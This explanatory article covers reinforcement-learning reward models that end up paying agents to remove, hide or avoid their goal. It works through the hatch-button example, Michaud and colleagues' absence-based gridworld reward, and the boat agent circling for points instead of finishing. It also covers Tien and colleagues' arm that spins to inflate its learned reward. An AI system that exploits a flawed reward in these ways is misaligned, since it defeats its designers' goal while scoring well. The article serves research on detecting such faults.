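# Learned rewards that pay an agent to destroy, hide or avoid its goal

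## Reward functions, learned rewards and what it means to reverse a goal

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine by scoring what it does. A rule called the reward function gives each of the machine's steps a number, and training changes the machine's behaviour to increase the total. Programmers can write this rule by hand. For tasks that are hard to capture in a written rule, they fit one to data such as human ratings or recorded demonstrations, and the result is called a learned reward, or reward model. A learned reward may match its data closely and still give its largest totals to behaviour that destroys, hides or avoids the goal. Such a reward is reversed, meaning that the machine does the task worse as its total reward increases.

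### A robot and a green block

In a simple example, a small robot has to reach a green block on a flat floor, which a camera on the ceiling films. The program that steers the robot is the agent, and everything it acts on, including the block and camera, is the environment. At each step, the agent receives the latest image and chooses a move. Its rule for choosing is its policy, and one recorded run of a policy is a rollout. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the robot drives onto the block or after 100 steps.

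The designers only want the robot to get onto the block. The true reward is the reward function that expresses this goal. It gives 1 on the step when the robot gets there and 0 on every other step. Outside test environments, nobody has the true reward in exact form.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

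G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route wins. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also reads 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Where luck plays a part, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, and a policy that no other policy beats is optimal.

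The robot receives no more reward once an episode ends. It loses nothing under the true reward, because a robot on the block has no reward left to collect. But if a reward function gives positive reward on ordinary steps, ending the episode means the robot misses the reward from the remaining steps.

### Three ways to learn a reward

Even a goal as easy to state as "a robot on the block" can call for a learned reward, because the program receives only pixels and must recognize from them whether the robot has arrived. A bare success signal also does not show whether the last move helped, changed nothing or undid earlier progress, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. The robot rewards in their survey are meant to score progress along the way.

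The simplest method is regression. Someone collects rollouts in which every step has a score, then trains a neural network to predict the score from the image. In a test environment the scores can come from the true reward, as they did in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). On real robots, people may have to supply the scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a technique called reward sketching, in which a user draws a rough curve of how an attempt is going instead of labelling every moment.

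Comparing is easier than scoring. A person watches two attempts and picks the better one, and researchers turn the choices into numbers by assuming a model of how people choose. In a version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse, the probability that the person prefers attempt B to attempt A is

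P(B over A) = exp(βG_B) / (exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B))

where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two attempts and β expresses how reliably the person picks the higher one. Let B reach the green block in 15 steps and let A never reach it, so that the returns are 0.86 and 0. With β = 1 the model predicts a vote for B about 70 per cent of the time; with β = 5 it is nearly 99 per cent. Fitting runs the formula backwards, in search of a reward function whose returns make the recorded votes probable.

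A reward function can also be learned from demonstrations, without votes or scores. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person steers the robot to the block several times, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that driving would be optimal or nearly optimal. A simpler variant in robotics treats the later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that combines progress labels with comparisons. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the progress label t/T, so the halfway frame gets 0.5, and the same model also learns to pick the better of two attempts. This labeling is accurate only if progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues warn that real work is less even, since a robot may wait, search or undo what it has done.

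### What counts as reversal

Fix an environment and a learned reward. Some policies achieve the goal. Others fail to achieve it and instead remove it, hide it or avoid it. The learned reward is reversed in that environment if a policy that removes, hides or avoids the goal earns a higher learned return than every policy that achieves it. In symbols, let Ĵ(π) be the expected return of policy π, counted in learned reward. Reversal means that there is a removing, hiding or avoiding policy π⁻ with

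Ĵ(π⁻) > Ĵ(π⁺) for every policy π⁺ that achieves the goal.

The inequality is strict, so a learned reward of 0 on every step does not count as reversed. It is useless for training, but it gives every policy the same return.

Suppose the learned reward for the green block is "1 if the ceiling image contains no green, otherwise 0". On the bare floor this works, because the robot can only make the green vanish by driving onto the block, which ends the episode. A robot that starts 15 steps away receives 0.86, the same as under the true reward. Now suppose there is also a button, 5 steps from the robot, that drops the block through a hatch without ending the episode. If the robot presses it, the learned reward gives 1 on every remaining step, for a discounted total of about 58, while the true return is 0. Adding the hatch has reversed the learned reward, even though the function itself is unchanged.

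Small details of the environment can determine whether a learned reward is reversed. If the episode ends as soon as the green vanishes, by whatever means, pressing the button earns 0.95 and driving to the block earns 0.86, so the reward is still reversed. If the button is moved 20 steps away, pressing it earns only 0.82, and driving to the block again earns more. A claim that a learned reward is reversed is therefore incomplete unless it names the environment.

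Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward can match the true reward in one environment and be arbitrarily wrong in another. Suppose some actions lead to different outcomes in the second environment than in the one where the reward was learned. For any choice of expected rewards for those actions, some reward function has exactly those values in the second environment and still agrees with the true reward, in expectation, on every action in the first. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. It proves that such reward functions exist, but a training method may or may not learn one.

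A reward can be wrong without being reversed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated grid called Lavaland, in which a designer writes a reward for ground with dirt, grass and a target, but does not think of lava. In a world that does contain lava, an agent that maximises this reward goes straight through it, which could destroy a real robot. The agent still heads for the target, because the reward is wrong only about the route. In the room with the hatch, the reward gives the wrong value to the goal itself, so the agent does best by giving the goal up.

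We cannot tell from a trained agent's poor results which of these faults is present. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The agent trained with the true reward had a return of 360.3, and the one trained with a learned reward had 141.9, both measured in true reward. The second agent still scored, so the learned reward was clearly of some use. The shortfall may come from the reward or from the training that was supposed to maximise it. Good behaviour does not prove that the reward is sound either, since an agent that never happens to find the button will drive to the block even where the reward is reversed. So it matters whether a case of reversal is based on measured reward values, a trained agent's behaviour, or a thought experiment like the hatch.

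### Four forms of reversal

Reversal takes four forms.

- The absence of the goal pays. An absence-based reward is high whenever the goal object is out of sight, and a removal action, such as pressing the hatch button, collects it without achieving the task. Michaud and colleagues measured such a reward in a small gridworld and imagined, but did not run, an object that would destroy the goal.
- Finishing costs. Ordinary steps pay something and the step onto the block pays less, or ordinary steps are free and that step carries a charge. A robot that parks beside the block until time runs out then earns more than one that drives onto it, however late.
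- Every value has the wrong sign. The behaviour that the designers meant to score highest now scores lowest, as when a coding error flipped the sign of the reward in OpenAI's training of the language model GPT-2.
- The sensor or the check goes dead. The block stays where it was, but a robot that covers the camera or switches off the test for success gets the score that belongs to a real arrival.

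One reward can fit more than one of these descriptions. In the hatch example, the agent could also earn the reward by putting a cloth over the lens, because a covered camera shows no green. The two actions differ in whether they change the block or the measurement of it, and engineers would guard against them in different ways.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

The individual numbers a reward function outputs can be a misleading guide to whether a goal has been reversed, because very different reward functions may have the same optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, or by any other positive factor, scales every return equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, while a negative factor reverses the ranking. Michaud and colleagues note that even a change that looks minor, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can alter behaviour substantially.

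Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the numbers and keep the policy. Its background is the practice of giving agents small bonuses to help them along, which can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball may learn to touch it again and again and neglect the game. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in this practice to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, with 0 for every state that ends the episode (running out of time included). A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

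F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted sum of these bonuses over an episode is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, because the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once. No policy can change the starting state, so every return from that state shifts by the same amount and the optimal policy stays optimal.

Individual rewards can still look perverse. Let Φ be the robot's distance from the block, counted in steps, and let the robot start 15 steps away with γ = 0.99. A first step towards the block earns a bonus of 0.99 × 14 − 15 = −1.14, while a first step away earns 0.99 × 16 − 15 = +0.84. Driving to the block is still the best policy, though anyone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the reward drives the robot away. The last step of an episode cancels whatever a retreat earned, so every policy's return drops by the same 15. An odd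 value on one step is a reason to compare returns, but is not by itself evidence that the goal has been reversed.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive rescaling and potential shaping may lead to a worse policy. For a single known environment, Skalse and colleagues worked out the full set of changes that keep the optimal policies, and it includes more than rescaling and shaping.

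Even adding the same number to every reward, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constant shift, can change which behavior earns the most. If all episodes have the same length, the shift adds the same amount to every return, so their ranking stays the same. But the robot's episodes differ in length, because reaching the block ends them. With 0.1 added to the true reward at each step, driving to the block earns about 2.3, while waiting out the full 100 steps earns about 6.3. Waiting and then driving onto the block on the last step earns about 6.7. The best policy still reaches the block, so the reward is not reversed, but it now favors delaying arrival for as long as possible.

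## The gridworld reward that scored a missing goal as a reached one

In 2020 Michaud and colleagues found an absence-based reward in a simpler setting than the room with the hatch. Their environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right. The agent has to reach and cover it.

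Michaud and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning. It is about auditing a learned reward before anyone uses an agent trained on it. They argue that a goal may be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict the turns but knows where the drive will end. If rewards and policies are related in the same way, engineers should find a wrong objective more easily in the reward function than in the agent's moves.

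### Fitting the reward

A neural network learned by regression to predict the true reward for each step from two greyscale images of the board, one from before the step and one from after it. Each image was 11 by 11 pixels, so the network had 242 pixels as input. The true reward was 1 if the agent had just reached and covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The training data came from rollouts of an expert policy, one that already did the task well.

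The scores came straight from the environment, so they contained none of the noise and bias of human judgement. Michaud and colleagues therefore expected the method to give a more faithful reward than algorithms that work from human data. The network did well by the usual measure, as its output closely matched the true reward on steps from CoinFlipGoal.

### Two rules that agree

Here s is the image before a step and s′ is the image after it. The environment's own code finds the goal blocks visible in s and checks whether the agent covers one of them in s′. It returns 1 if so and 0 if not.

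The network had learned something closer to a rule that uses only s′, returning 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the step and 1 if none is.

The two rules agree on an ordinary CoinFlipGoal step. Both give 0 while the agent is on its way and the block is in view, and both give 1 when the agent moves onto the block and hides it. The shortcut works because the board always has exactly one goal and only the agent can cover it.

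The rules give different rewards, however, if the agent stays on the goal for a second step. The block is then already out of sight in s, so the true rule gives 0, while the learned rule gives another 1. The network matched the true reward closely on CoinFlipGoal, so the rollouts probably contained few such steps, perhaps because episodes ended on arrival. Michaud and colleagues do not say when an episode ends, though the size of the learned return depends on it.

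### The gradient maps

The first evidence for the learned rule came from gradient maps, also called saliency maps. For a single step, the researchers compute the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel, ∂R/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the reward changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. They then draw the sizes of these derivatives as an image of the board, where the strongest marks show the pixels that affect the predicted reward most.

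Michaud and colleagues show maps for six steps, and in all of them the pixels of s′ matter far more than those of s. This surprised them, because the environment's code takes the goal's position from s. A network that barely responds to s cannot be computing the reward in the same way, and from this they guessed the rule about visible goals.

A gradient map could not have confirmed the guess, because it describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, and removing a whole block is a large change. Many rules that use only s′ would also produce strong marks in s′ and weak ones in s. The researchers therefore treated the maps as a source of hypotheses. They also tried four other, more elaborate methods of tracing an output back to its inputs, including Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, and found that these performed poorly on their tasks.

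### Three edited boards

To test the guess, Michaud and colleagues gave the network counterfactual inputs, which were pairs of images that CoinFlipGoal would never produce. They did not use an agent at this stage.

| Edited board | True reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent just arrived on one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
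| Many goal blocks, with the agent just arrived on one | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

The empty board is the most direct evidence that the learned reward was based on the goal's absence. The board had no goal to reach, but the network scored it as if the agent had reached one.

The board with two goals shows the opposite error, a real success that scores about 0. It also rules out the possibility that the reward learned a different shortcut, returning 1 whenever the agent is in either corner. Expert rollouts might fit that shortcut equally well, because an expert has no reason to visit the corner without a goal, but it would have given a score of 1 to the agent on one of two goals.

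With many goals on the board, the guessed rule itself turns out to be incomplete. It predicts 0, and the network's output was far below that. Michaud and colleagues accordingly redescribe the function as one that gives negative reward when goal blocks are present, where they had first thought of it as giving positive reward when goals are absent. A rough formula would be

R̂ ≈ 1 − k

where k is the number of goal blocks still visible after the step. It gives 1 for the empty board, 0 when one block remains in view and a large negative number for many. Even this is only approximate. With two blocks in view it gives −1, whereas the network's outputs in that situation, which the researchers measured in a later test, were only slightly below 0. The training images never showed more than one goal block, so the data did not determine what the network should output for two or twenty.

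The maps and the edited boards agree, but these are only a few hand-made inputs to one small network. Another network trained on the same rollouts from different starting weights might have learned a different shortcut, and the paper does not report how often this one appears.

### Agents that succeeded anyway

Michaud and colleagues next built a second environment, TwoGoals, with a goal block in both corners. Reaching either one earns a true reward of 1. They tested the network they had already fitted on CoinFlipGoal on the new board. Its output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative when the agent was not on one.

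The researchers used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train some agents on the true reward and others on the learned one, and measured all of them by their true return. The two groups did almost equally well in both CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals, even though the learned reward is never clearly positive and is about zero for a success. The confidence intervals cover only the chance variation from using a limited number of evaluation episodes, so they do not show how much the result would vary from one training run to another.

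The agents in TwoGoals were not misled because they lost less reward by reaching a goal sooner. For example, if the "slightly negative" value is −0.1, the nearest goal is 6 steps away and the episode stops after 10 steps, an agent that goes straight to the goal loses 0.1 on each of the first five steps and nothing on the sixth, for a total of −0.5. An agent that arrives on the tenth step gets −0.9, and one that never arrives gets −1. Going straight to the goal is still best if the episode continues after arrival, since an agent that remains on the block loses nothing more.

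Up to the moment of arrival, the learned reward in this example equals the true reward R, scaled down and shifted:

R̂ = 0.1R − 0.1.

The scaling changes nothing. The shift makes the agent hurry, because its sign is opposite to that of the shift that made the robot delay reaching the green block.

The deeper reason is that on both boards the agent could make a goal block vanish only by covering it, so an agent that tried to reduce the number of visible goals had to do the task. TwoGoals changed the network's outputs a great deal but offered no new way to obtain them. New options separate two rewards that used to produce the same behaviour. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) explains this with the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake in one kitchen.

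Michaud and colleagues write that learned rewards can "sometimes get lucky". Their result also shows that an error found by editing an input may have little effect on the agents. The board with two goals exposed a serious error in the network's output, but that error did the agents almost no harm.

### The imagined object that destroys the goal

Michaud and colleagues then imagine an environment in which luck would no longer prevent failure. The board contains an object that removes every goal block as soon as the agent reaches the object. The learned reward would draw the agent to it, and the agent's true return would be 0. The researchers did not build the object or train an agent with it, and they discuss the case in a single paragraph without numbers.

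In a hypothetical example, the goal is 6 steps from the agent, an object that destroys the goal is 3 steps away, and the agent has at most 10 steps. The learned reward is 1 if no goal is visible after a step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that nothing ends the episode early and that later rewards count in full. An agent that walks to the goal and stays there earns 1 on each of steps 6 to 10, for a learned return of 5. An agent that walks to the object earns 1 on each of steps 3 to 10, for a learned return of 8. The true return is 1 for the agent that goes to the goal and 0 for the one that goes to the object.

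Now suppose that reaching the goal ends the episode, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The agent that reaches the goal collects a single reward on the sixth step:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

For the agent that destroys the goal, the episode continues to the limit, and every step from the third onwards pays:

0.9² + 0.9³ + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 4.6.

The true return is 0.59 for the policy that reaches the goal and 0 for the one that destroys it. Under either set of rules, every policy that reaches the goal earns less learned reward than the one that destroys it, so the learned reward reverses their true ranking on this board.

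Removal has a much larger advantage when success ends the episode. If nothing ends the episode early, removal earns more reward than reaching the goal only when the object is nearer than the goal. If success ends the episode, removal can earn more even when the object is distant. Removing an object 9 steps away leaves just two steps with no goal in view, but those are worth 0.9⁸ + 0.9⁹, or about 0.82, compared with 0.59 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal earns more only when the object is 10 steps away, where removal earns 0.39.

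The learned rule is also not just the true reward with potential shaping added. Jenner and Gleave (2022) stress in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that such shaping preserves the ranking of policies however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Here the true reward ranks reaching the goal above destroying it, while the learned rule ranks destroying it higher, even though the two produced equally good agents on the boards that the researchers tried.

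The measurements support the prediction for seven of the eight rewarded steps in the example. In those steps, the object has already made the goal block disappear, and the network gave a board with no goal block a value close to 1. In the remaining step, the block disappears, so s shows a goal and s′ does not. The gradient maps suggest that this difference would not affect the network's output.

The object itself is a larger uncertainty, because it would add pixels that were absent from the network's training and could raise or lower its output. The wording of the rule would not prevent this, since the network's response to many goals had already departed from the rule. As with the hatch button, an agent would have to come across the object during training before it could learn to prefer it.

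### Whether anyone has run the experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds the goal-destroying object and trains an agent in its presence on a reward based on the goal's absence. The public code for the original experiments, HumanCompatibleAI's *interpreting-rewards* (2020), had not changed since 11 December 2020 when an index of software projects checked it in May 2025. Adam Gleave, one of the three authors, later co-wrote two related papers, but neither includes this experiment.

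Jenner and Gleave tried to make learned rewards easier to read by searching for a potential that turns a confusing reward into a simpler one with the same optimal policy. On a 10 by 10 gridworld, their method recovered a plain reward at the goal from versions they had obscured with shaping. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations remained noisy after the same treatment, which suggests that they contained real errors and were not just in an unfamiliar form. The study did not give an agent a way to remove the goal.

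One environment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earns true reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers learned a reward from simulated judgements comparing recorded stretches of behaviour. The agent that supplied the recordings spent most of its time inside, so the data contained little information about the outside room. The researchers then froze the learned reward and computed new policies for it from scratch. Some of these policies did much better than the agent that supplied the recordings, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

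The cause was spuriously high reward in places that the recordings had barely covered. If that reward exceeds any available inside the room where the agent was supposed to stay, the new policy does best by leaving. The learned reward then favours avoiding the goal, and the researchers computed the resulting behaviour. But the high values were accidents of the network in unfamiliar states, not the result of a rule that treats a missing goal as a success, and nothing in the two rooms allowed the agent to destroy its goal.

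*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents can discover removal actions when removal increases their reward. The paper collects surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Seekers had learned to use ramps to get over walls. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into the corner of the play area at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The game's reward was handwritten, and removing the ramps served its intended purpose by helping the hiders stay hidden, so this was not a case of reversal. The example does make it less likely that an agent would overlook a goal-destroying object 3 steps away.

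In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same scoring system would probably not have produced the circling if the targets had been elsewhere. Similarly, the learned reward for the green block was reversed only when the room had a hatch.

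The closest recent experiments with learned rewards involve robots that act on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy on scores from the reward model Robometer. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and in another 14.1 per cent it opened the upper drawer further instead. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the same robot was trained on the simulator's record of task completion, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

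The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. Over 120 trials for each kind of policy, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer. Unlike in the gridworld study, the researchers trained agents on a faulty learned reward and counted what the agents did. But the fault was different, because opening the wrong drawer leaves the requested one where it was. Success also rose along with the failures, whereas a reversed reward should lower the success rate.

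Current robot reward models may also be less prone to the gridworld network's mistake. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a successful attempt in which a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A camera in front of the robot shows every step, but the camera on its wrist faces the front of the drawer and misses the opener going in. Most of the models credited the attempt when they had the front view but not when they had only the wrist view. An absence-based reward would instead treat the unseen object as a sign of success. However, one attempt is weak evidence, and an object hidden from a badly placed camera differs from one that no longer exists.

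Developers have also begun to train reward models on images much like the edited boards. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that was trained partly on altered images as negative examples. Some show a different object in the target's place, and others show the robot's gripper in the same position but without the object it was holding.

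## Why training data can leave success and disappearance indistinguishable

In the gridworld recordings, the goal disappeared at every success and at no other time, so an absence rule, which rewards disappearance, fitted the recordings about as well as the true reward. The green block task has the same structure. Suppose engineers record 1,000 attempts on the bare floor, before anyone installs the hatch, and label every step with the true reward. Four cases are conceivable after each step, but the recordings contain only two.

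| Block after the step | Task done? | In the recordings? | True reward | Absence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view | No | Yes, on most steps | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | Yes | Yes, at every success | 1 | 1 |
| Gone | No | Never | 0 | 1 |
| In view | Yes | Never | 1 | 0 |

The two rules disagree only in cases that the recordings don't include. One such case occurs when the agent removes the block without completing the task, for example by pressing the hatch button.

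Many other rules fit too. Let D be 1 if the robot has just done the task and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the block is gone and 0 otherwise. D equals A on every recorded step, so the reward

R̂ = wD + (1 − w)A

has no training error for any value of w. It is the true reward at w = 1 and the absence rule at w = 0. When the hatch later swallows the block, D is 0 and A is 1, so the agent receives 1 − w. The recordings contain no information about w. Its value depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training algorithm.

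More recordings of the same kind do not narrow down w. Comparisons between attempts do not help either, because the return of each recorded attempt does not depend on w, so the model predicts the same votes whatever the value of w.

A few examples of the missing case may have little effect. Suppose the 1,000 attempts contain 15,000 steps, and in three of these the block is gone because somebody picked it up. The absence rule is wrong on only those three steps, so its mean squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.067 for a useless rule that always predicts 0. Correcting the absence rule would barely reduce the error that training minimises, and an engineer who checked only that error would probably approve the reward.

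### Collecting, cleaning and clearing

Many ordinary jobs end with something out of sight, but the same thing can happen when the job isn't done properly. A robot can clear litter from a path by bagging it or by kicking it under a hedge. It can scrub out a stain or cover it with a rug, and it can clear a table by loading the dishes into the dishwasher or by smashing them on the floor. In recordings of people who do these jobs properly, the object always disappears because the job was done, so the recordings contain no examples of it disappearing for another reason.

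Success and disappearance look different when the task is to put a cup on a saucer, because success leaves the cup in view. A rule that rewarded missing cups would fit recordings of that task badly.

A reward model that receives images only of the path cannot distinguish bagged litter from hidden litter, whatever its training data. A camera inside the litter bag would supply the missing information, but litter would still leave the path in every recorded success, so a rule that rewards the absence of litter from the path would fit the data as well as before. The training data must also include cases where litter left the path but never reached the bag.

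A reward model may also learn cues other than disappearance. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain is still there. A reward that had learned to score the wiping motion or the passage of time would rise anyway. In good demonstrations, the stain vanishes as the robot wipes and time passes, so a model trained on them could learn to reward motion, including useless wiping, or disappearance, including covering the stain with a rug. The data do not determine which error the model will make.

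### The score display in Seaquest

Early experiments suggest that networks often learn whichever cue is easiest to compute. In one, from the same 2020 paper as the gridworld, Michaud and colleagues trained reward networks on two Atari games, Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. The true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise, and each network had to predict it from the game's four latest frames in greyscale.

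To find out which parts of the screen mattered, the researchers blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In Breakout the most important region was usually around the ball, as one would hope, but in Seaquest it was the score display.

Breakout shows a score too, but its display changes one step after the reward arrives, too late to help with the prediction. Seaquest's display changes immediately, so its network could predict the reward from any change in those pixels, without reading the digits. When the researchers erased the display, the Seaquest network's output became much noisier, while the Breakout network's output stayed the same.

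They then trained agents on these rewards for 10 million steps, with and without the display, and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. The table gives each agent's true return.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score erased | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score erased | 934.0 | 540.0 |

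These returns are weak evidence of how much damage the wrong cue did. In Seaquest, erasing the display cut the return by 24 per cent for the agent with the learned reward, but by 47 per cent for the agent with the true reward. In Breakout, the agent with the learned reward lost 37 per cent, although its reward network had not been using the display. Something besides the reward must have changed between the runs.

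The blurring test is better evidence, because it shows that a network can fit a reward well without learning much about the game if a simpler signal always accompanies success. Relying on the score display did not reverse the reward, because a Seaquest player can change the display only by earning points, so it tracked success in the game as well as in the data.

### High accuracy and failing robots

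Two years later, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They call a reward misidentified if it predicts held-out comparisons well but produces poor behaviour when an agent maximises it.

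Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They then made that policy act at random for a set share of the time, from never to always, to produce recordings that ranged from expert to random behavior. They used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair. The largest data set contained all 52,326 pairs from 324 recordings. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these pairs, then trained an agent on that learned reward for a million steps.

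In each pair of figures below, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

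On all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the competent agent did, so weak training cannot explain these failures. The reward for the reaching task comes close to reversal as defined earlier, but the researchers compared the failing agent with only one competent policy, not every policy that achieves the goal.

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward network's input included distractor features, which play no part in the true reward, and one of these was the speed of the arm's joints. In the recordings, fast joints happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to give slightly more reward for speed. By spinning much faster than anything in the recordings, the agent turned this small effect into a large predicted reward. Removing the distractors improved performance drastically, and performance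 fell almost linearly with the number left in.

Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because the problem was in a feature relevant to the task. Let x be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. Leaving out the other terms, the true reward falls with distance from the mouth, as −|x| does. The network learned something closer to x. The two are identical when x is negative, and most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. With the spoon 0.2 units behind the mouth, −|x| gives −0.2 and x gives +0.2. The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, a region missing from most of the data that it could reach just by continuing to move.

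Another test on the feeding task withheld information about the food from the reward network, which could not tell a swallowed mouthful from a spilled one by the spoon's position alone. The resulting agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4.0 per cent of attempts, against 97.3 per cent when the reward network could also observe the food. An agent with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded in 99.0 per cent, so the reward network needed to observe the food even though the agent did not.

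More data of the same kind helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but the reaching arm's only from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent. The arm's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even as its reward model became more accurate. Neither extra data nor a larger network made the scratching robot succeed, but it improved sharply when given an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred. The network already had the forces and positions needed to work this out, but that calculation was harder to learn than the shortcuts.

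Learned rewards are not always misidentified. Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest data set, the learned reward gave a competent runner a score of 816 and the agent trained on that reward only 191. The reward ranked the two correctly, and the agent performed badly because its training failed to find the higher-scoring behavior.

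### Robot reward models in 2026

Both of these studies used small networks trained from scratch on one task. Current robot reward models usually start from vision-language models, which are trained on vast numbers of images and texts and can to some extent recognize a spill or a broken plate. But their robot data are still lopsided, because researchers mostly record successful demonstrations and often discard or withhold failures.

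Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts scored by people from 0 to 100. ReWind was trained on expert demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. GVL is a method for prompting a general model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress without robot-specific training. The researchers measured the fraction of pairs of attempts that each model ranked in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would give 0.5.

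The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or mid 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. Accuracy on tool use was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the worst model did little better than chance.

In one example, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate, and some landed outside the plate. GVL and ReWind kept raising their scores during the spill. A reward based on the absence of nuts from the cup would make this mistake, because the cup empties whether or not the nuts land on the plate. A reward for the pouring motion would make the same mistake, and the test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

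Tian and colleagues then added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. The researchers drew these examples from the evaluation tasks and used the human preferences to select the rewards, so some of the gain may come from hints about those particular tasks.

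Retraining produces larger changes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade whole attempts from 1 to 5. Most of their videos were successful demonstrations, so they created artificial failures by cutting videos short and by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out. The average error was 0.845 grades with these examples and 1.450 without them, even though the training data still included real failures from RoboArena. On new RoboArena videos, the artificial failures made no real difference, with errors of 0.806 and 0.797. Real failures from one type of robot had evidently taught the model little about failures elsewhere. The full test also contained failures made by the same two methods, which favoured the model that had trained on them.

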